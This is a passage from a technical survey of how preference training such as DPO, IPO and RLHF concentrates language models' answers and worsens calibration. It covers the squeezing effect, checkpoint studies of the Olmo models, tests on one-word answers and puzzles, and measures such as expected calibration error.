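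In practice, arbitrary labels can cancel out, because many similar pairs train the same network. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a model with 7 billion parameters and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair, with the slightly higher one labelled the winner. When they trained on both kinds of pair, the margins on the tied pairs barely grew. A consistent bias, such as raters always favouring the more familiar drug, would not cancel out.

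Leaving ties out also has a drawback, because the model can learn to strongly favour one of two equally good replies. As Chen and colleagues note, the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar quality before DPO. When Chen and colleagues trained only on pairs with a clear preference, the model predicted preferences close to 0% or 100% on tied pairs it had not seen. At a β of 1, the margins on those tied pairs had a standard deviation of 7.9, so a shift of one standard deviation changed the odds between two equally good translations about 2,700-fold. With ties in the training data, the standard deviation was 2.7, which corresponds to a change of about 15-fold. These results show how sharply DPO separates equally good replies, but they do not establish that distinct answers disappear, because two translations of one sentence are often rewordings of each other.

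Adding ties to ordinary DPO made the translations worse. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the loss so that a tie is a possible outcome. In one version its predicted probability is

P(tie) = 2 / [2 + exp(m/2) + exp(−m/2)],

which peaks at 50% when m is 0, so a pair with a tie label pulls its margin back towards zero. This version translated about as well as ordinary DPO on clear pairs and stayed closer to the reference model. However, a margin of zero preserves the reference odds, as equal rewards do, so a tie label does not make two answers equally common.

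Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, instead trains the log of the odds shift towards a fixed target of 1/(2β) for each labelled pair. At a β of 0.1 the target is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. If ibuprofen always beats aspirin in the data, an even split still becomes 99.3% to 0.7%, but IPO does not push the split any further.

### The squeezing effect

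Lowering the probability of one answer can also concentrate probability among the others. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It follows from the way a softmax turns logits into probabilities.

Take a position in a rejected reply where the next word names a drug. The model gives ibuprofen 70%, acetaminophen 20%, aspirin 8% and naproxen 2%, and the rejected reply says naproxen. The calculation treats the four logits as free to move independently and uses a step size of 1:

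1. The push lowers naproxen's logit by 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.
2. It raises every other logit by that answer's own probability: 0.70, 0.20 and 0.08.
3. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit's change gives 1.410, 0.244, 0.087 and 0.008, which add up to 1.748.
4. Dividing by that total gives 80.6%, 14.0%, 5.0% and 0.4%.

Naproxen's probability fell by only 1.6 percentage points, but ibuprofen's rose by 10.6. The other 9 points came from acetaminophen and aspirin, which no rater had rejected. Measured against a target of equal shares, the collapse index rose from 0.39 to 0.55 in one step. The table repeats the calculation with a different answer pushed down each time.

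| Answer pushed down | Ibuprofen | Acetaminophen | Aspirin | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Naproxen | 80.6% | 14.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Acetaminophen | 87.7% | 5.6% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Ibuprofen | 59.6% | 28.1% | 10.0% | 2.3% |

For a simple classifier with a softmax output, Ren and Sutherland prove that training against an answer always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely remaining answer. The probabilities of the other answers tend to fall when one answer already dominates, and fall further when the rejected answer was rare to begin with.

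The calculation leaves out the upward push on the chosen reply, which matters a great deal when both replies continue the same text. If each reply is a single word, the chosen word's logit rises, the rejected word's logit falls by the same amount, and the effects of the two pushes on every other logit cancel. With aspirin chosen, naproxen rejected and a change of 1 in each logit, the shares become 62% for ibuprofen, 18% for acetaminophen, 19% for aspirin and 0.7% for naproxen. Ibuprofen loses probability, but its ratio to acetaminophen stays at 3.5. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation and argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts differ. The contexts usually differ in longer replies, because once the two replies diverge, the model predicts the next word of each from a different text.

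Their experiments used models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and 5,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets. On 500 of the prompts, they tracked the chosen and rejected replies, rewordings of both, replies to other questions and random sentences. All of these lost probability during DPO. To find where it had gone, they took the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen reply and added up the log-probabilities. In eight epochs the total rose from −113 to −63, faster than supervised fine-tuning had raised it for the chosen replies, which means the model was assigning much more probability to its most likely next token. Like other token measures, this one may partly reflect fixed phrasing.

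More supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the decline steeper. Developers commonly fine-tune on the chosen replies first. This eventually makes the rejected replies less likely, so their probability is already lower when DPO starts to reduce it.

The source of the replies matters for the same reason. In off-policy training, the replies come from people or another model, and many are improbable under the model being trained. In on-policy training, the model writes both replies, so the rejected one is usually more probable than in off-policy training. Ren and Sutherland illustrate the difference with a 50-class classifier. Pushing down its most likely class moved probability to other likely classes, whereas pushing down a class with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 moved probability to the top class and lowered nearly all the others. They did not track language models during on-policy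 training, so their evidence that it reduces squeezing is indirect. The table above also suggests that on-policy training only partly prevents squeezing. A model that gives acetaminophen in a fifth of its replies could easily have written the rejected answer in the third row, and pushing that answer down concentrates the remaining probability even more.

### When the two answers resemble each other

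Razin and colleagues found that the chosen reply can lose probability when both replies are one token long, even though the cancellation should prevent this. They trained models to prefer one word over another on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives the chosen word's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Chosen word's probability | Words that gained |
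|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | "yes", "Yes" after a space |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "sure", "Maybe", "No" |

In the third row, the chosen token's loss of probability is mostly harmless, because the tokens that gained probability belong to the same answer class. In the first row, the probability moved to the opposite answer.

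This happens because logits in a real network do not move independently. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers and compares it with another list stored for each token. In a miniature version, each list is a single number, and a word's logit is its stored number times the prompt's number, h. The stored numbers might be −1 for "No", −1.5 for "Never", −1.2 for "Nope" and +1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" then raises h by 0.5, the difference between their numbers. This lowers the logits of all three negative words and raises that of "Yes". If the words start at 20%, 10%, 60% and 10%, they end at 18%, 7%, 50% and 25%. "No" has gained relative to "Never", as the label requires, but "Yes" is the only word whose probability has risen.

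Pairs of equivalent answers may be especially prone to displacement, because a model is likely to represent ibuprofen and aspirin in similar ways. Razin and colleagues scored this similarity using the model's internal representations of the two replies, and showed that high-scoring pairs contribute most to displacement. In one test they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss. Their analysis covers replies from any source, so training a model on its own replies would not by itself protect it from this form of displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also links displacement to pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference, but argues that such pairs may still be useful for a different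 training method.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, try to give a general rule for where the probability goes. Let g be the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make a reply more likely. After one small step, the chosen reply loses probability if

g(chosen) · g(rejected) > |g(chosen)|²,

that is, if the two directions are closely aligned and the rejected reply's is longer. Their probability-mass-shift theorem then has two cases. If the chosen reply falls, the rejected one does not rise, and the probability flows mainly to the reply that was most likely before the step. If only the rejected reply falls, the probability flows to the chosen reply, to the most likely one, or to both.

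The condition for the chosen reply's probability to fall is correct, but the claim about where the probability goes in the first case does not always hold. In the miniature example, the probability of "No" falls, and so does that of "Nope", the most likely word. Jian and colleagues also state that the chosen reply's probability never falls relative to the rejected reply's. This holds for the ratio between the two probabilities but not for the difference. When Llama-3-8B's probability for "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, the difference between "Yes" and "No" shrank from nearly 100 percentage points to at most 3.

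Their experiment illustrates the second case. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 11 × 12 and sampled 500 replies. The five most probable correct replies became the chosen set, and five incorrect ones became the rejected set. The model's most likely reply was not a preferred one, and they left it out of both sets. During DPO, the chosen replies became more probable and the rejected ones less probable, as intended, but the omitted reply also became more probable. The experiment used only one arithmetic question and a model with half a billion parameters, so it shows that this can happen but gives little idea of how often. Adding the omitted reply to the rejected set would be an obvious remedy here, but nobody can list every likely bad reply to an open-ended question.

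### Variants that limit the damage

As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland run supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected replies before DPO, so that the rejected replies are no longer improbable when DPO pushes their probability down. They tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B with two language models as judges. Before DPO, the judges preferred replies from the model trained this way to those from the model trained the usual way 47% of the time. After four epochs of DPO, one judge preferred them 69% of the time and the other 60%.

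Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, separate three faults in DPO. The first, absolute drift, is the joint fall of the chosen and rejected replies. Squeezing is the flow of probability to outputs that were already likely, and valley collapse is the disproportionate suppression of replies that were already rare. Their remedy weakens the push on a rejected reply once it has become improbable. It multiplies the rejected reply's term in the margin by

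gate = σ(50 × (s − 0.10)),

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the reply's tokens. The gate is 0.99 when s is 0.20, 0.5 when s is 0.10 and 0.02 when s is 0.02. Because the gate also slows the growth of the margin, the upward push on the chosen reply lasts longer.

They compared the gate with other variants on Pythia-410M. DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term by the same factor for every pair, and Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the implied rewards towards fixed values. The table gives changes in log-probability, so −11.9 means chosen replies became about 150,000 times less likely.

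| Method | Margin | Chosen replies | Unrelated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| Fine-tuning on both replies, then DPO | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| DPO with the gate | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Ordinary DPO had nearly the largest margin and the worst side effects, so the margin is a poor measure of how training changed the distribution. Fine-tuning on both replies reduced the loss among unrelated replies but not among chosen ones. The gate gave the best results, though Cal-DPO came close without it.

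The problem is worse in some models than others, and model size alone does not explain why. On the same dataset, ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen replies by 6.2 units in Qwen1.5-7B and by 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On the second dataset, it raised their log-probability by 1.1 in LLaMA-7B. The largest model in any of the probability measurements described here has 8 billion parameters, so the size of these effects in today's leading models is unknown.

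The gate would not solve the problem of one-sided labels. If ibuprofen always beats aspirin in the data, the gate barely weakens the downward push on aspirin when aspirin's probability is 20%, and removes most of it by the time that probability reaches 2%. But the upward push on ibuprofen continues, and as ibuprofen approaches 100%, aspirin's share has to shrink.

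## What experiments show about when models collapse

In theory, every stage of training can concentrate a model's answers, so experiments are needed to find out which stages do. In 2022, a pseudonymous writer called Janus published what Parikh credits as the earliest description of mode collapse in models tuned on human feedback. When Janus asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model concentrated its probability on 97. Janus suspected that RLHF was the cause, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had made this model by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples.

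A reply in 2023 compared the model with its base version and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The RLHF model did not collapse onto 97, and the base model was not consistently the most varied. The reply identified no strong reason why RLHF should cause more collapse than supervised fine-tuning. However, it tested only a handful of prompts, mostly requests for random numbers, and measured only the entropy of the next token. One critic objected that a model can have many possible next words at every point and still end every story with a wedding. An early OpenAI model did this after too much training to maximize a reward for positive sentiment.

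In 2024, O'Mahony and colleagues measured the variety of next-token predictions and of finished outputs at each stage of a controlled series of training runs. Their paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, reports that supervised and reward-based tuning had different effects on the two measures. Researchers who measure only one could therefore attribute collapse to the wrong stage.

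### Base and chat models with a known target

Comparing a base model with its finished chat version shows how much spread the whole process removes, but not which stage removes it. In 2024, Lovering and colleagues compared eight open models this way, using prompts whose numbers fix the target distribution. In two of their three sets of prompts, each prompt has two possible answers. One of these sets is the marble task, and the other is very short stories, such as lightning striking a tree in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars. The third set asks for a number drawn uniformly from a short interval, such as the whole numbers from 2 to 4. The chat models also received an instruction to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text.

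| Prompts | Entropy lost between base and chat | Chat entropy as a share of the target's | Equivalent collapse index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marbles | 0.50 bits | 47% | 0.53 |
| Short stories | 0.36 bits | 42% | 0.58 |
| Number from an interval | 1.19 bits | 55% | 0.45 |

The interval prompts give the cleanest comparison because the base models already put between 82% and 96% of their probability on valid numbers. On the marble prompts, part of the change reflects learning to answer at all. For the interval prompts, adding the lost 1.19 bits back to the chat models' entropy gives about 2.4 bits for the base models, slightly more than the target's 2.27. The base models were thus about as spread out as they should have been, although individual numbers may not have had the right share.

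Lovering and colleagues state that every chat model was too concentrated on all three sets, but their figures show that Mistral-7B-v0.1 was very slightly too spread out on the interval prompts. The models were far from matching the targets. On the prompts with two answers, always giving 70% to the option with the larger number came closer to the target than any of the 12 chat models they tested, including four from OpenAI. All 12 are at least two years old, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

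### Which stage removes the variety

To locate the loss, researchers need a copy of the model from the end of each training stage, and few developers release them. The Olmo 3 models are an exception, and Karouzos and colleagues followed three lineages that start from the same base model with 7 billion parameters:

- Think learns from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two teacher models, then goes through DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.
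- Instruct starts from Think's supervised checkpoint. It then trains on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, with the reasoning removed, followed by its own DPO stage and the same kind of reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It has six versions, which differ in the kind of task rewarded or the length of training.

The researchers tested 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions that people disagree on. They removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring, so the results cover only final answers. The table gives the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

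| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct were trained with the same sequence of methods and ended with similar variety, but they lost it at different stages. DPO reduced Instruct's variety by 23 points and Think's by only 4. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to Think having little variety left to lose when DPO began. On three mathematics and code tasks, DPO slightly increased Think's variety.

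Earlier studies attributed collapse to DPO in story writing, to the reward stage in creative tasks, and to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning. The Olmo results suggest that each finding may hold for the models tested but not in general. DPO would seem a major cause of collapse to a researcher who had only the Instruct checkpoints, but almost harmless to one who had only the Think checkpoints.

Instruct's figure of 62% for supervised fine-tuning also reflects an increase, because that stage started from Think's supervised checkpoint, which had kept 38% of variety. Supervised training on broader data therefore restored 24 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method itself narrows a model.

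Karouzos and colleagues conclude that where collapse occurs varies with the composition of the data, but their comparison did not change the data alone. The two supervised datasets differ in the number of teachers, whether they include reasoning, and the tasks they cover, and the two lineages start from different checkpoints. The comparison is good evidence against blaming one method, but weaker evidence that the number of teachers is what matters.

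RL-Zero's 93% seems to favour reinforcement learning, particularly since these runs had no penalty for moving away from the base model, but some of that variety consists of mistakes. On school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models answered between 50% and 61% correctly, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Mistakes do not explain all of the variety, however. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think model from reasoning, its accuracy on algebra problems fell to about 49%, matching the RL-Zero version trained on mathematics, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were still twice as varied.

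Removing mistakes accounts for much of the loss of diversity on some tasks and little of it on others. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 83% of the fall in embedding distance remained on a test of following precise instructions, between 57% and 64% in mathematics, and 38% on one set of programming problems. Under 10% remained on another set of programming problems, where most of the apparent collapse was the disappearance of wrong programs.

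Stories can't be checked this way, and variety in them is valuable in itself. The effective number of different stories in 16 attempts fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both Think and Instruct, but a language model acting as judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

Reasoning before answering did not cause the Think model's loss of variety. When Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty block of reasoning so that the model answered at once, accuracy fell on all six tasks with checkable answers, but variety stayed almost the same. Stories became slightly more varied. Turning reasoning off had different effects on other models. It made most of the models that Parikh tested less conventional. When d'Aliberti and colleagues turned it off in five commercial models solving puzzles, the correct solutions of Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3 became more varied, while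 those of GPT-5.6 Sol became less varied.

### One-word answers at each stage

Parikh also found the largest change at the supervised stage, using a much simpler test. Each checkpoint answered each of the 96 prompts in the One-Word Census 20 times. The table shows the average entropy of the answers, in bits.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
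|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

The first step is larger than the later ones in every row, but it also includes the model learning to give a one-word answer at all. To separate the two effects, Parikh measured how much probability each checkpoint gave to the answers that were most popular among 105 finished models, about six per category. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In Olmo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning left that figure at 68% but strengthened the preference, raising the favourite's share of the probability on these answers from 44% to 58%.

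Supervised fine-tuning seems mainly to have strengthened preferences the base model already had, though there are exceptions. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never answered "serendipity" in 199 replies to "Pick a word", but after supervised fine-tuning it gave that word 14% of the time, more often than any other. DPO then reduced the figure to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%.

The findings of Parikh and of Karouzos and colleagues agree, but they aren't fully independent, because the Olmo and Tülu models both come from the Allen Institute for AI. Later training doesn't always narrow a model's answers. DeepSeek v3.2, for example, descends from the same pretrained model as v3-0324, through continued training and a new method of reinforcement learning. In the census, v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in only 7.

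### What finished models have in common

In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of all replies from the 105 finished models. When asked for a desert, the models answered Sahara 99% of the time, and when asked for a mountain, they answered Everest 96% of the time. In the median category, the most common answer accounted for 58% of replies. Replies varied more in categories without an obvious best example, such as virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23%. When Parikh let the models pick any word, 46% of the replies were "serendipity", although the models gave 122 different words in total.

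Pooled figures like these reflect both how repetitive each model is and how much the models resemble one another. A very high pooled share does show that the models are repetitive on average. The average model answered "oak" about 95% of the time when asked for a tree. Since the average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, the models' average consistency on that prompt must be at least 0.95², or about 0.90. For "serendipity", the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.21. The pooled share for that word could arise if about half of the models gave it every time, or if all of them gave it about half the time.

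People's answers are more varied than models'. Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed members of 20 of the same categories, using each student's first response. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students', and the models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. To remove the effect of repeated replies, Parikh also gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with complete data on people. The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. The tasks differed in that the students wrote lists and the models gave one answer.

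Models rarely give some answers that are common among people. Among the students, 14% named orange as their first fruit, but the models gave it in 3 of 828 answers. When models avoid the favourite answer, they usually give the same second choice. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup. Asking for something unusual concentrates the answers on different items. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the replies were durian and 34% were rambutan.

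Models with light post-training or training towards a particular persona were the least conventional. Assistants from large companies were the most conventional, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked highest. This fits the idea that post-training causes collapse, but size, age and amount of post-training tend to be correlated in this group, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over time, but several of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models became less so.

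### Why larger models can be less varied

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) avoided some of that confusion by studying size within model families. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote many stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model then described each of eight features of every story in one word, such as the location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers averaged the entropy of those words.

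Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories as their size increased. NoveltyBench first reported this reversal for ordinary prompts. Springer and colleagues found that it persisted when they asked the model to brainstorm ideas first. Requesting several stories in one conversation produced more variety, but less than the base models produced. Under these requests, variety still fell with size in the Qwen models and stayed roughly level in the Llama models.

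The paper suggests that larger models lose more variety because they fit the fine-tuning data more closely. In its supervised training runs, the models that assigned the highest probability to held-out fine-tuning examples also wrote the least varied stories, and adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. Cross-entropy training would have this effect if the example replies are less varied than the base model's. The explanation is less certain for the released Qwen and Llama models, because their developers also used preference training, and comparing model sizes does not separate its effects from those of supervised training.

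### Collapse among correct solutions

When the replies are stories or one-word answers, it is not entirely certain that two of them are equivalent. D'Aliberti and colleagues remove most of that doubt by using puzzles whose solutions are checked by a program. Their benchmark has five types of puzzle: colouring graphs, reaching a target number by arithmetic, writing short Python programs, solving algebra problems by different sequences of steps, and choosing ingredients under constraints.

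Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of five types of puzzle with three methods of reward optimisation, repeating every run with five random seeds. In 14 of the 15 combinations of method and puzzle type, two correct replies were less likely to give different solutions after training. The largest drop was in the Python tasks, where the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after one of the methods. Because the experiment compares the same model before and after a single kind of training, it gives firmer evidence about reward optimisation than any comparison of finished models.

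The puzzle result also seems to contradict the 93% of variety that RL-Zero kept, but the two experiments differ in their training data and in how they measure variety. The puzzle runs went over 384 training problems of one type eight times, while each of the main RL-Zero runs drew on about 105,000 prompts. The RL-Zero figure includes variety among wrong outputs, and the puzzle measure does not. Together, the results suggest that reinforcement learning removes equivalent solutions when training rewards the same few problems repeatedly, and that it can leave general variety largely intact.

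The seven leading commercial models that d'Aliberti and colleagues tested were already highly concentrated. The puzzles came from the first three of the benchmark's five difficulty levels. GPT-5.6 Sol's 95% rate of matching colourings, against an expected 19%, came from the third level, the hardest of the three. Eight replies to a problem at that level contained an average of only 1.16 different colourings.

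Asking many more times helped little. The next table shows what GPT-5.6 Sol produced in 512 replies per problem. Each range spans the averages for the three levels.

| Puzzle | Known solutions per problem | Different solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 222 to 355 | 1.3 to 3.8 |
| Choosing ingredients | 16 to 17 | 4.9 to 6.9 |
| Algebra | at least 5 | 1.0 to 1.9 |

Models with high accuracy still gave similar replies. After the researchers corrected for formatting, the seven models solved about 99% of the problems, but two correct replies differed only 23% of the time on average. The most varied small model, with fewer than 2 billion parameters, solved 27% of its problems, and its correct replies differed 57% of the time.

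Some of the concentration came from the prompts. The algebra prompts contained advice about the order of operations, and without it GPT-5.6 Sol found almost one more solution in every eight correct replies. The tests of commercial models also cannot show which training stage caused the concentration, because the developers do not release the intermediate versions.

### When one side becomes the default

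Collapse matters more when the equivalent answers express different values. Dierking and colleagues produced it deliberately, using 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The questions cover six dimensions on which cultures differ:

- accepting hierarchy or expecting an equal voice;
- putting the individual or the group first;
- avoiding uncertainty or tolerating it;
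- valuing achievement or care and quality of life;
- planning for the long term or the short term;
- indulging desires or restraining them.

For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side. They used supervised fine-tuning on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini. They also used RLHF on Llama 3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. They kept questions about work and family out of the training data to test whether a preference spread to new topics.

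After three passes of supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 favoured the trained side on nearly all of the unseen questions, including 99% of those about work and family. RLHF had a similar effect when β, the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model, was low. The trained side was the default on 92% of questions with a β of 0.001, but on only 52% with a β of 0.2, which is about what an untrained model would score when averaged over both directions of training. DPO made the trained side the default on almost all questions at every β tested, from 2 down to 0.05.

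#### Flipped labels

Real raters disagree, so Dierking and colleagues repeated the RLHF runs after reversing the preference on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. If the model had reproduced the proportions in those labels, it would have favoured the majority side on 75% or 55% of questions.

| Share of labels reversed | Majority side is the default, β = 0.2 | Majority side is the default, β = 0.001 |
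|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 92% |
| 25% | 58% | 93% |
| 45% | 47% | 70% |

With weak regularisation, a 75/25 split in the labels produced the same result as unanimous labels. The reward model had learned the majority's view as a general rule and applied it to nearly every question, including those labelled the opposite way, so the minority view was lost before the language model's training began.

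Dierking and colleagues attribute the lower figure, 70%, to the small reward gaps that the model learned from nearly balanced labels, typically 0.01 or less. But at a β of 0.001, a gap of 0.01 still multiplies the odds by about 22,000 at the optimum. Another possible explanation is that the reward models trained on these labels scored the majority side higher on only about two thirds of the unseen questions. The language model may therefore have become one-sided on most questions but favored the minority side on some of them. The percentages don't show whether this happened, because they count which answer was more probable on each question, not by how much.

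#### Losing the ability to take the other side

A strong default would do little harm if users could override it. To test this, the researchers described one side's principle in the prompt and told the model to answer accordingly. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching answer for both sides. For Llama 3.1, the share of steerable questions fell from 88% to 27% after 48 training steps, and to 0.9% by the end of supervised fine-tuning. With DPO, the share stayed above 80% at a β of 2 but fell below 25% at a β of 0.05, even though the default had moved almost completely in both cases. A model can therefore have a one-sided default and still follow instructions to take the other side.

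The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. A language model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full agreement with the requested side and 4 was neutral. For requests to argue against the trained side, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The fine-tuned model could still argue for the option it almost never selected, so the multiple-choice result overstates how much it had lost.

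Many of the failures seemed to involve recognition. Dierking and colleagues asked the model which of the two answers expressed a given principle, without asking it to adopt that principle. The share of questions it got right for both sides fell from 76% to 11%. They then trained the finished models on these recognition questions alone. Steerability returned to 95%, and the models still defaulted to the trained side on 90% of questions. The recognition and steering prompts used similar wording, which may explain some of the recovery.

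A second experiment, using American survey questions that political groups answer differently, weakens the evidence for a link between recognition and steerability. After supervised fine-tuning towards one group, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

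## How preference training makes models overconfident

When a question has only one correct answer, training that concentrates probability on a single response makes the model more confident in that response, whether or not it is right. Many methods measure confidence from these probabilities, so collapse can worsen calibration as well as reduce variety.

### From a sharper distribution to overconfidence

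Suppose a model answers 200 questions, each with one right and one wrong option. On 100 hard questions, it gives its preferred option a 60% probability, and that option is right 60 times. On 100 easy questions, it gives its preferred option a 90% probability, and that option is right 90 times, so the model's confidence matches its accuracy in both groups.

Reinforcement learning now rewards every correct reply. The model draws its replies at random, so it sometimes gives the less likely option. Its expected accuracy is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% on the hard questions and 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% on the easy ones, an average of 67%. Always giving the preferred option would raise the average to 75%. If nothing distinguishes the questions where the preferred option is wrong, training can increase the reward just by making that option more frequent. For the same reason, the person at the lights does best by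 always guessing green.

Suppose training goes part of the way and raises the odds of every preferred option to the power 2.5. The 60% becomes 73.4%, the 90% becomes 99.6%, and the average accuracy of sampled replies rises to 72%. But the preferred options haven't changed and are still right 60% and 90% of the time, so the model is now overconfident on both groups. Confidence based on agreement between samples also rises, because about 73 out of 100 replies to a hard question now give the same answer, up from 60.

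DPO can sharpen the distribution without any sampling, partly through the squeezing effect, which moves probability to answers that were already likely.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of this fault is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

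ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. In the example, the hard and easy questions form two bins of equal size.

| Questions | Share right | Confidence before | Confidence after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard | 60% | 60% | 73.4% | 0.134 |
| 100 easy | 90% | 90% | 99.6% | 0.096 |

The ECE is 0 before training and ½ × 0.134 + ½ × 0.096 = 0.115 afterwards.

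A model's confidence can be useless even when its ECE is low. A model that guesses at random among four options, with 25% confidence each time, has an ECE of zero. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) criticizes ECE for ignoring how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. In the sharpening example, AUROC is 0.70 both before and after training because sharpening changed the confidence values but not their order.

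ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable because researchers use different bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of answers, and obtain the model's confidence in different ways.

### Evidence from finished models

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes an early case in which a model trained with RLHF looked very miscalibrated, but using a temperature of 2.5 on every test largely corrected the problem. That temperature would exactly undo the sharpening in the example above, where training raised all the odds to the same power. The paper warns that more intensive training might distort confidence in ways that no temperature can repair.

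The best-known case is GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained model less so. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so a loss of knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference. However, the report compares only the start and end of post-training, and only in one model, now several generations old.

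Later in 2023, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* traced the problem to a different stage. It found that instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, significantly damaged calibration, and that synthetic training data made the damage worse. Three epochs of RLHF afterwards added no significant harm. As with the loss of variety, a later stage can look harmless because an earlier one has already done most of the damage.

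More recent models show the same overall change. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The average ECE was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned ones. Putting the questions in the chat format that users normally see raised the average further, to 0.22. Accuracy improved at both steps.

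ECE rose much more in some models than in others. It went from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B. The Gemma model answered 42% of the questions wrongly, so its ECE is about what it would be if the model were 100% confident in every answer. These comparisons cover all of post-training, so they don't separate the effect of preference training from that of the other stages.

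### Three methods on the same data

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps each on data from the same benchmarks, which covered reading comprehension, common sense, news topics, school mathematics and trivia.

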